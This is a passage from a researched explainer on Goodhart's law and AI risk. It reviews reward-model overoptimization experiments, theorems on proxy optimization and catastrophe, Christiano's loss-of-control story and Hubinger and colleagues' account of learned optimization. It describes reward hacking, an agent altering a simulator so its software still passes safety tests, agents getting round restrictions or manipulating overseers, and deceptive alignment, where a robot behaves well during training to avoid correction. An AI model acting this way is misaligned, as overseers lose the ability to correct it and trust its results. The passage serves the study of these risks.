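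Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step starts from the model the previous step produced, so it doesn't have to wait for the original model to produce an unusual answer by chance. But the logarithm slows the decline in the gold score, which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the *d* of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. They also extended the reinforcement-learning curves beyond the fitted data, but they had chosen the formula for those curves by trying several on the same experiments. That formula can't be right for very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

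Researchers who made the risk argument earlier had claimed only that a proxy fails when optimized hard enough. In this case, researchers could predict approximately when it would fail and how much quality they would lose.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models were better proxies. As they grew, *b* fell smoothly, so the peak moved further out and became higher. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of all sizes did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score considerably, while repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

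When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This was surprising, because one might expect a more capable model to find the proxy's flaws sooner.

This fits poorly with the highway experiment, in which larger networks did more harm, and with the general claim that more capable optimizers exploit smaller flaws. Both findings can be right. The traffic agents learned their task from scratch, so a larger network could find a strategy that a small one never found. Both language models began with broadly sensible answers, and the researchers compared them after they had moved the same distance from their starting points. But the researchers tested only two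 sizes, so the result casts doubt on the general claim without refuting it.

The KL penalty, the standard precaution, made training settle at a shorter distance from the original model, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Developers could have got the same gold score by stopping training earlier. The penalty did allow a higher proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warned that this finding might depend heavily on the settings they used.

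KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-*n* did to achieve the same improvement. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

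They also calculated what should happen if developers collected new human comparisons during training and used them to build a new reward model. If developers do this *k* times, at equal steps of *d*/*k*, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the gains add up to *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*), which is *bd* log *k* more than a single run would achieve. Four rounds would add about 1.4*bd*. This result was calculated rather than measured, and the formula must fail at some point, since it implies that gains would grow without limit as the steps got smaller. But it gives some support to the idea that people can deal with a failing proxy by replacing it, as the school did when it wrote a new test.

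### Matching the curves to the four types

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy to interpret the two constants. In the regressional type, if the goal and the independent noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, a proxy score of U comes with an average true value of

U × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of the noise).

The same rule made V half of U in Garrabrant's example, where more optimization never did harm. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise had a different distribution (a heavy-tailed one, for instance) or another type of failure occurred.

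The researchers thought extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible for the fall, and so for *b*. As the language model changes, its answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and so reward the language model for rambling. In other experiments they ran, optimized models did write very long answers where short ones would have been better. At first, the proxy and gold scores rise at different rates. The researchers attributed this difference, which involves *a*, to regressional Goodhart.

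They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. For example, if length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, adding words does not improve an answer. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but they warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could.

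This is a sensible reading of the curves, but the experiment didn't test it. A fitted constant can't show which mechanism produced it, and two of the four types look alike in the data. The evidence is strongest for the conclusion that simple bell-shaped noise alone can't explain a fall.

### What a gold score can show

Because the gold model is itself only an imitation of human judgement, the experiment measured the gap between one reward model and another. It left out the gap between people's choices and what they want. One of the study's own examples shows why this matters. The language model received the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy picked the best of *n* answers:

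| Answers to choose from | Proxy's choice | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Goodhart's law would predict the move from the sponge to the tornado. But the gold model, which stands in for the truth, gave the pothole its highest score, so on this question it rated a wrong answer above the right one. Single questions are much noisier than averages over many, and three rows are too few to show a trend. Still, if optimization exploits errors in the gold model as well as in the proxy, the gold score will understate overoptimization.

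Gao and colleagues acknowledged the missing gap and the possibility that two reward models share mistakes. They also noted that they mostly used one setting, although a second gave visually similar results.

Their formulas also bear on the risk argument because, taken literally, both imply that the gold score falls without limit as *d* grows. The researchers describe the *b* term as leading to an unbounded loss in the limit. The experiment came nowhere near that limit. The worst any of the models could do was give a bad answer, and developers who watched the gold score could stop at the peak. Outside the laboratory, developers have no gold score to watch, but users usually notice a bad answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, observes that failures in large models rarely look like a total collapse at the task. More often the model learns to look good under evaluation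 without doing what people wanted, which is harder to detect than a collapse.

### Training without a separate reward model

After 2022, many developers adopted methods that do without the reward model. The best known is **direct preference optimization** (DPO), which trains the language model directly to make the answers people preferred more likely and the ones they rejected less likely. Without a reward model, such methods might seem to have no proxy to over-optimize.

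Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, and varied how far each could move from the original model. They used GPT-4, another language model, to judge whether the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset. When models could move far from the original, they often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

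The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well when the share of comparisons won replaced the gold score. A formula with the best-of-*n* form fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that the curve has a peak than that its formula contains a logarithm.

These methods still use a proxy, but it is inside the language model. In ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. DPO works backwards from this, treating the change in an answer's probability as its reward, and fits these implied rewards to people's choices.

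Those choices don't fully determine how the trained model should behave. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, the trained model fits the data as long as that remains true. A model that gives each of them half the time fits, but so does a model that always gives C, because A and B then both have zero probability. Real prompts have far more possible answers than anyone could rate, and in a small artificial task Rafailov and colleagues found that training moved a substantial amount of probability to answers outside the data.

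This is the problem of the mango and the smileys in a trained model, where researchers could watch it happen and measure the loss.

In these experiments, larger models did better. The smallest began to over-optimize almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not solve the problem, so training also exploited other flaws. The result on size is hard to compare with earlier ones because a larger model here is both a stronger optimizer and a better proxy, and being a better proxy seems to have mattered more.

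### How far can the data support optimization?

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped but had no simple formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their formula, the greatest gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

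The reasoning starts from a simplified world in which the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply:

1. A model that moves K nats from the original can raise its average true reward by at most σ√(2K). For the best of 1,000 answers this is about 3.4σ, and a chooser with perfect knowledge would in fact gain about 3.2σ.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can never identify anything better than the best of those. For bell curves, that best value grows only as the square root of a logarithm.

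The lower of the two limits determines the result. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly log M, there is no information left for further optimization to use. The amount of data needed also grows quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score by varying how many answers the proxy could choose from, up to 8,192. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the gold model's labels were clean, and 94.7% to 96.3% when the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels.

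The square root itself is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most of the comparisons and slightly better for the smallest proxies with noisy labels. The tests clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root, so extra data seems to bring sharply diminishing returns.

The theory explains why improvement stops but not why it reverses. In the construction behind the theorem, the proxy rates every answer at its expected true value given the comparisons, much as Smith and Winkler's decision-maker does after correcting for unreliable estimates. Further optimization against such a proxy may not help, but on average it does no harm. Trained reward models don't correct their ratings of unfamiliar answers in this way, which is presumably why their gold scores fall. Some researchers have tried to compensate by combining several reward models or by lowering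 the scores of answers the models rate less reliably, and Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that both methods can reduce overoptimization. They have not yet tested their own formula on human preferences or on a model changed by reinforcement learning.

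## Has anyone proved that optimizing a flawed goal ends in catastrophe?

In the experiments with reward models, over-optimization could produce nothing worse than a bad answer. Nobody can responsibly run an experiment that could end in catastrophe, so some researchers have looked for mathematical proofs instead. They have proved that optimizing a flawed goal can do great harm under certain assumptions, and what the proofs imply about real AI depends mostly on those assumptions.

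### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a human who values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The human gives the robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

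Their example is a company that recommends content online. It values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and its true utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The company includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

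Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the robot shifts resources evenly towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The total then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimization process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, so the process would not have settled yet. This turns Russell's remark about extreme values into a theorem by adding the assumption it needed, that resources are limited. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the end state "may not even be suboptimal", since the unmentioned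 attributes might matter very little.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to a given level or below, however low that level is. The first, which they call compactness, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the given level. The second is that some attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

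The proof starts with the set of possible states that are at least as good as the chosen level. Because this set is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy score by lowering an attribute the proxy omits, if that attribute has room to fall. The highest proxy score overall must therefore belong to a state below the chosen level. This holds for any optimization method because the proof concerns only the final state.

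The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* assumes that the world contains arbitrarily bad states, and shows that optimizing the proxy leads to them. A reviewer summarized it in much this way in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. The summary of the reviews also records doubts about whether the results apply to current systems.

### Neth's two objections

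Neth tests the second theorem on a smaller example, where true utility is happiness, *x*, plus beauty, *y*. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20, so each extra unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total utility of about 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. The robot therefore reduces beauty to zero. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 for happiness, and *x* ends at log₂ 19, or about 4.25. Whether this is good or bad depends on the starting point:

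- From 3 of each, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25.
- From 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25.

Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether optimization will do harm, and Neth calls it too weak in this respect. The theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum for beauty is low enough, and here it is zero. The size of the disaster depends almost entirely on how far the neglected attribute can fall. If beauty could fall to −100, the freed resources would raise happiness only to about 4.32, and the total would be about −96.

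Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it rules out any measure of utility that has a floor. Suppose we convert *x* + *y* to a scale from 0 to 1 that keeps every state in the same order. The robot would behave as before, and starting with 3 of each would still lead to a worse state, with utility falling from 0.998 to 0.986. But compactness would fail, because every state, however extreme, would score above 0.

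The theorem is about arbitrarily large losses, which are impossible if utility has a floor, so this is not a mistake in the theorem. But this does mean that compactness is the wrong condition for an argument about catastrophe, because human extinction could be a catastrophe even if utility had a floor.

Neth proposes two other conditions. **Minimal Balance** holds if every best possible state has at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum, in which case optimizing the proxy never reaches a best state. **Actual Balance** holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves the world worse than it was. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from 3 of each.

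Actual Balance gives the right answer in both cases, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. It assumes that things would be worse than now if a certain attribute fell to its minimum, and the first theorem shows that the attribute will fall that far. For many proxies the assumption is plausible. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the number of papers published, where no number of papers would make up for their having no significance. But somebody has to defend the assumption for each proxy, and "worse than now" may mean only slightly worse.

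Neth therefore also measures how much is lost by optimizing the proxy. Compared with the best possible state, the loss is about 2.4 from either starting point, so it would be worth giving up as much as that to find out the true utility and maximize it instead. Compared with the starting state, optimizing the proxy loses 1.75 when starting with 3 of each and gains 0.25 when starting with 2 of each. The theorems cover only where optimization ends, not how long it takes to get there.

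The first theorem also helps explain Goodhart's original observation. Neth notes that it covers proxies people do not value in themselves, such as test marks. If such a proxy competes with the true goal for the same resources, as marks and understanding competed for the pupil's 30 hours of preparation, the correlation between them breaks down, however strong it was before.

### Can a proxy be safe from hacking?

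A proxy that leaves things out might still be safe if it leaves out only what doesn't matter. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine when this is possible. They call a proxy **hackable** if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) where the first scores higher on the proxy but the second scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

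"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

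These results hold only if the robot either cleans a room or does not. Suppose it can also toss a coin and clean the attic only if the coin lands heads. By the first proxy, this policy scores 0.5 on average, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0. The owner prefers the clean kitchen, valuing it at 1 and the coin toss at 0.5, so the proxy that seemed safe is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly all proxies are hackable. If the robot can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This holds even if the robot considers only policies that score close to the maximum. If the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, however, there is always at least one useful, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

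This supports the premise that practically any goal people give a machine, including a reward for a narrow task, will differ somewhere from what they want. But one disagreement, however small, is enough to make a proxy hackable, and it may never arise in training. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but neglected the dishes would score badly on the proxy and well by human values. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that nobody had rigorously established the claim, made by Bostrom and others, that even slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic.

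A slight error in a goal can cause a large loss in an artificial world. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal. Reaching the real goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it gets another chance. The proxy is correct except that it also gives one-twentieth of that reward for each step spent at the stepping stone. Suppose the real goal is worth 100 but comes up only once in a thousand steps. Pursuing it yields an average of 0.1 per step, while staying at the stepping stone yields 5 per step under the proxy, so an agent that maximizes the proxy stays there forever. The agent fails to achieve what its designers wanted, but it does no damage.

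The damage can also depend on how often the proxy is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a proxy equal to the true goal plus an error. If the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, and the goal and error both follow bell curves, their formula implies that the proxy and goal remain clearly correlated among the top scorers until one selects only about one option in 50 billion. If very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the correlation among the top scorers can turn negative, and their rule of thumb is to select at least the top 14%. They also construct a worst case in which the worst outcomes have the most extreme errors, as in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions. Expected true value then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the errors average zero. *Take Goodhart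 Seriously* later made a similar distinction between useless and harmful optimization. All these results take the distribution of errors as given, so we cannot use them to determine which case a real AI system is in.

### Extinction as a hypothesis

None of the models so far contains anything that stands for the end of humanity. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, address that outcome directly. They use the name **Extinction-level Goodhart's Law** for the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true. The weak version, which they discuss, is about the limit of unlimited optimization and does not say how much optimization is dangerous or whether anyone could build a system capable of it. They set out a typical argument for it:

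1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people need their bodies and their environment. The agent might also kill people to stop them from interfering.
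4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent. It could work through people, build other machines, break the restrictions or do something that nobody had foreseen.

Despite its name, the hypothesis depends on much more than Goodhart's law, because only its first step is about proxies and the others are about resources and power.

Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a mathematical model must contain to test this argument. They compare this to predicting whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still could not answer that question, however precise it was. Similarly, a model for testing the extinction argument must not treat human concepts as basic. If the agent only chose between buttons marked "help" and "harm", we would learn nothing about how hard it is to define harm. The model must also let the agent take apart nearly anything,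 and some of its outcomes must represent extinction. In the boat-racing game, a crash might represent the captain's death, but no outcome represents human extinction.

The model must also include at least one way for the agent to get around restrictions, such as people it can influence or a restriction that is a physical object. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade somebody to act for it, build a second robot out of its own parts, rub out the chalk, or discover a previously unknown way to manipulate its overseer.

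By these standards, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't test the argument. The things people value are basic quantities in it, no state represents extinction, and the version with a human in control has an off switch that always works.

A rigorous proof also requires that experts be able to find strategies for the agent and prove that they are close to the best possible. This is the only condition the real world fails to meet. Some forms of poker meet it, but they contain nothing like human extinction. Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets all of them may be too complex to analyze rigorously. Testing the hypothesis by experiment might mean building ever more powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk.

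They suspect that no suitable model exists but have not shown this, and they suggest studying parts of the problem separately in simpler models. If they are right, we can infer little from the lack of a proof about whether the danger is real.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) avoid some of this complexity by defining catastrophe without mentioning extinction. In their model, each outcome has a true value to the designer between −1 and 1. The agent's proxy reward also depends only on outcomes, so they call its goal **consequentialist**, in contrast to a goal that judges actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so it is a utility maximizer.

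Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images will do everything it can to produce high-scoring images, which may require a world that looks nothing like ours. The first outcome is worth roughly as much as leaving things as they are, and the second is worth close to zero. They set a threshold between these two values and count anything below it as a catastrophe. A catastrophe in this sense is seriously harmful but doesn't necessarily kill everyone.

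Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy goal is for the grid to have few outages and for the software to pass safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch either loophole after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

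Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, the best chance a capable agent has of bringing it about is averaged over the ways the world might be, and *p* is the highest of these averages. *D* is a KL divergence, which grows as the required performance rises further above what an arbitrary goal would achieve.

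Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simple case. To put numbers on it, suppose that every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and that one in a thousand is safe:

1. The world might be in any of a thousand conditions, and each makes a different batch of outcomes possible. Any given outcome is therefore possible one time in a thousand, so *p* is 1/1,000.
2. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which condition is the real one. The proxy's favourite outcome therefore needs a good chance of being safe in every batch.
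3. With an arbitrary proxy, the favourite is safe one time in a thousand. To make it safe half the time takes at least 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) bits per batch, or about 4.
4. A thousand batches need about 4,000 bits. A billion batches would need about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. The designer would also need safe alternatives for perhaps millions or billions of situations. But the theorem concerns only the information needed to find a safe outcome, which may be much less than a complete description of one. In the example above, half a gigabyte covered a billion situations. The designer would need terabytes for each situation only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They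 may be that rare among all conceivable records, most of which are gibberish, but a designer could exclude gibberish with a short rule.

The theorem doesn't allow for short rules, because it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences have patterns, so someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes form clusters. All the outcomes in a cluster have the same value, but knowing the value of one cluster still doesn't help predict the value of another. They argue that the required information could remain enormous, at least if similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible.

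That last condition excludes an important kind of cluster. "The grid keeps working as usual" covers a huge number of exact records. Each is very unlikely to be possible, but an agent can nearly always bring about one of them. If the designer values these records equally, *p* is close to 1, and the limit in the example drops from 4 billion bits to about 4. The theorem then gives no reason to think that writing a safe goal is impractical, though this doesn't prove that it is easy. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of such generalization to later work.

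The required information is large only if an arbitrary goal also leads to an outcome that is nearly worthless compared with the present. Yudkowsky argued something close to this in *Value is Fragile*, but the proof assumes it, so the theorem adds no evidence for it.

### What if the goal can change?

The theorems that predict severe harm assume a goal that stays fixed and an agent that pursues it to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways a robot with an incomplete proxy could benefit the human instead. One is for the robot to leave every attribute the proxy omits as it found it. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as the human does, any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the human. The other is for the human to revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that the goal is no longer fixed. This can work if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough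 for the human to react. At each step, the proxy should contain the attributes that currently add most to true utility for the resources they use.

In Neth's example, suppose the world starts with 1 unit of happiness and 4 of beauty, for a true utility of 5. Extra happiness takes few resources to produce at this point, so the human chooses happiness as the proxy. True utility rises to 6.64, the best possible, when there are 3.32 units of each. The human should then switch the robot off. If nobody does, true utility falls to 4.25.

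Neth objects that the human needs to know how much each attribute matters in every state, and that anyone who knew this would hardly need a proxy. He suggests instead that people stop the AI when things start getting worse, devise a better proxy and start again. They would then only need a sense of whether things are improving. Even that can be hard to judge, since harm may appear late or have some other cause. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution, this works only if the AI lets people switch it off.

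Kovarik and colleagues point out that if developers keep training an AI with human feedback, the whole process can be described as maximizing people's long-run approval, which is itself a fixed proxy. This is a serious problem if the AI plans ahead to influence the feedback. If it only responds to each correction, the description is still accurate but much less useful for predicting what the AI will do. The theorem from Marklund and colleagues doesn't settle whether this would end in catastrophe, because it assumes the designer specifies the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They recommend updating the goal continually, but leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

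Their third theorem, which they call **Goldilocks' Law**, covers agents that do not fully maximize. It adds a penalty for moving away from harmless, ignorant behaviour, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. As long as some harmless policies are better than others, there is some proxy and some level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than ignorant behaviour, however little information the designer provides. This resembles the peak that Gao and colleagues measured, although the theorem does not establish where the peak is or how much reaching it would help.

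Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. They also acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer changes and is not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective. The catastrophe theorem applies to an agent that maximizes the proxy its designers gave it, and does not establish whether a trained model does this.

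## How did the law's part in the risk case change when the systems became trained models?

In the smile case, Goodhart's curse and the theorems about catastrophe, one very capable machine pursues a slightly wrong goal to the end, and the loss is sudden. By 2019 this picture no longer matched how developers worked. They trained networks to score well rather than giving a machine a utility function they had written, and they could not tell what goals, if any, the networks had. Two texts from that year restated the danger for trained networks. One describes a society that slowly loses control to systems with measurable targets. The other distinguishes the score that drives training from whatever goal the trained system ends up with.

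### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that failure would probably not look like a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise. Part I of his post *What failure looks like* (2019) never mentions Goodhart's law, but it describes the law operating across a whole society. The story goes roughly like this:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country can't do this, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well.
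2. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so it makes measurable goals much easier to reach and leaves the others behind.
3. People use this power through proxies. Companies optimize profit, and police forces optimize complaints and the public's sense of security. At first these track real benefits. Eventually profit comes mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the sense of security comes from hiding failures.
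4. For a while people notice, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. As the world grows more complicated, this repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it over to machines, which again pursue something measurable.
5. Larger reforms then meet opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals, and a country that stops using them falls behind economically and militarily. Humans lose the ability to steer, perhaps without any moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

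This story doesn't require a superintelligence or any single disastrous proxy. Its claim about repair matters most, because it answers the obvious objection that people can replace a proxy when it fails. The Bank of England dropped its equation when it failed, and a head teacher can write a new test. Christiano accepts that people replace failing proxies, but expects that they will eventually need another proxy to judge the replacement. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared the result to handing all work to 100 billion new employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the arrangement.

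Christiano's evidence consists of familiar institutional failures and an expectation that machine learning will amplify them. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* accepts that easy targets will benefit more from machine learning than hard ones, but questions whether the outcome is likely enough to worry about. In the comments under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman was doubtful because he thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like manipulation for clicks. Christiano's story therefore requires AI that is very good at raising measurable targets but not much help to people who want to understand what is going on, and nobody has shown that progress will be so uneven.

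In the same comments, Christiano also discussed Goodhart's law and extinction. He wrote that where specifying goals is the only problem, developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people. They could train a system to do things that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable, and people would not accept a video of a massacre. He concluded that one should "only be concerned about your AI killing everyone because of inner alignment", the problem of a trained system acquiring a goal that its training score did not specify.

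Shulman replied that Christiano had described how such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of corrupting a sensor involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could notice and penalize, so this defence would fail only late. He agreed that a violent takeover would probably follow the loss of control, perhaps within about a year. On his account, broken proxies lead people to lose control over the future, but the killing would require a further cause.

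Part II of *What failure looks like* gives that cause. Training tries out many policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would find such policies. Influence is useful for many different goals, which suggests that these policies could be common. But training changes a system gradually, and it might produce roughly the right goal before the system is sophisticated enough to scheme. If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack gave them a chance to stop, and many could then fail together.

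Christiano expected people to solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, and added that he had more or less made the number up.

### The score and the goal

Three months after Christiano's post, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the two halves of the problem their usual names. Garrabrant was one of the five authors. They point out that training is an optimizer, because it searches for a network that scores well, but the network it finds may or may not be one. They call a network an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by some objective it represents. If it does, two separate things can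 go wrong:

- **Outer alignment** fails if the training objective differs from what the designers want.
- **Inner alignment** fails if the trained network pursues an objective that differs from the training objective.

For example, suppose designers train a program to walk through mazes to a door, and reward it only for reaching the door. The reward matches what they want, so there is no outer problem. But every door in training is red, and the program may have learned to look for red things. If so, in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would walk competently to the furniture instead of the door.

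Goodhart's law does not explain this failure. The reward was right, and the link between redness and doors broke because the surroundings changed, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires optimization to cause the collapse. The law's usual place in the risk argument is therefore in outer alignment, where people state a goal imperfectly and a machine exploits the imperfection. If inner alignment fails, even a perfect statement of human values in the training objective would not be enough.

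However, proxies reappear inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose reward measures clean floors correctly, but which has learned the goal of sweeping a dusty floor as many times as possible. The two goals lead to the same behavior until the robot has a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Goodhart's law applies here one level down, with the designers' reward as V and the robot's learned goal as U. The designers did not choose this proxy, and nobody can identify it by inspecting the network.

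Training may even favour learned proxies because they take less work to pursue. Disliking pain is simpler for a child than caring only about spreading its genes, which would require working out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a reason why training might produce a network that searches at all. Suppose training can supply *P* units of tuning, and the network will face *N* situations that each need different behaviour. Building in a search of strength *x* uses up *f*(*x*) units. Each situation then gets

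(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

because training must divide its tuning among the situations, while the network can search afresh in each. Take *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 10*x*². With one situation, nearly all the effort should go into tuning. With a thousand, tuning alone gives each situation 1 unit, whereas putting everything into search gives each 10. They call this a toy model, but it suggests that general-purpose systems are more likely to search than narrow ones.

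The most dangerous case they consider is **deceptive alignment**, in which a network with the wrong goal behaves well to avoid correction. In their example, the designers want a robot to go to corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B. There are five rounds, and only the first two are training. If the robot goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds and then switches to B, it reaches B three times.

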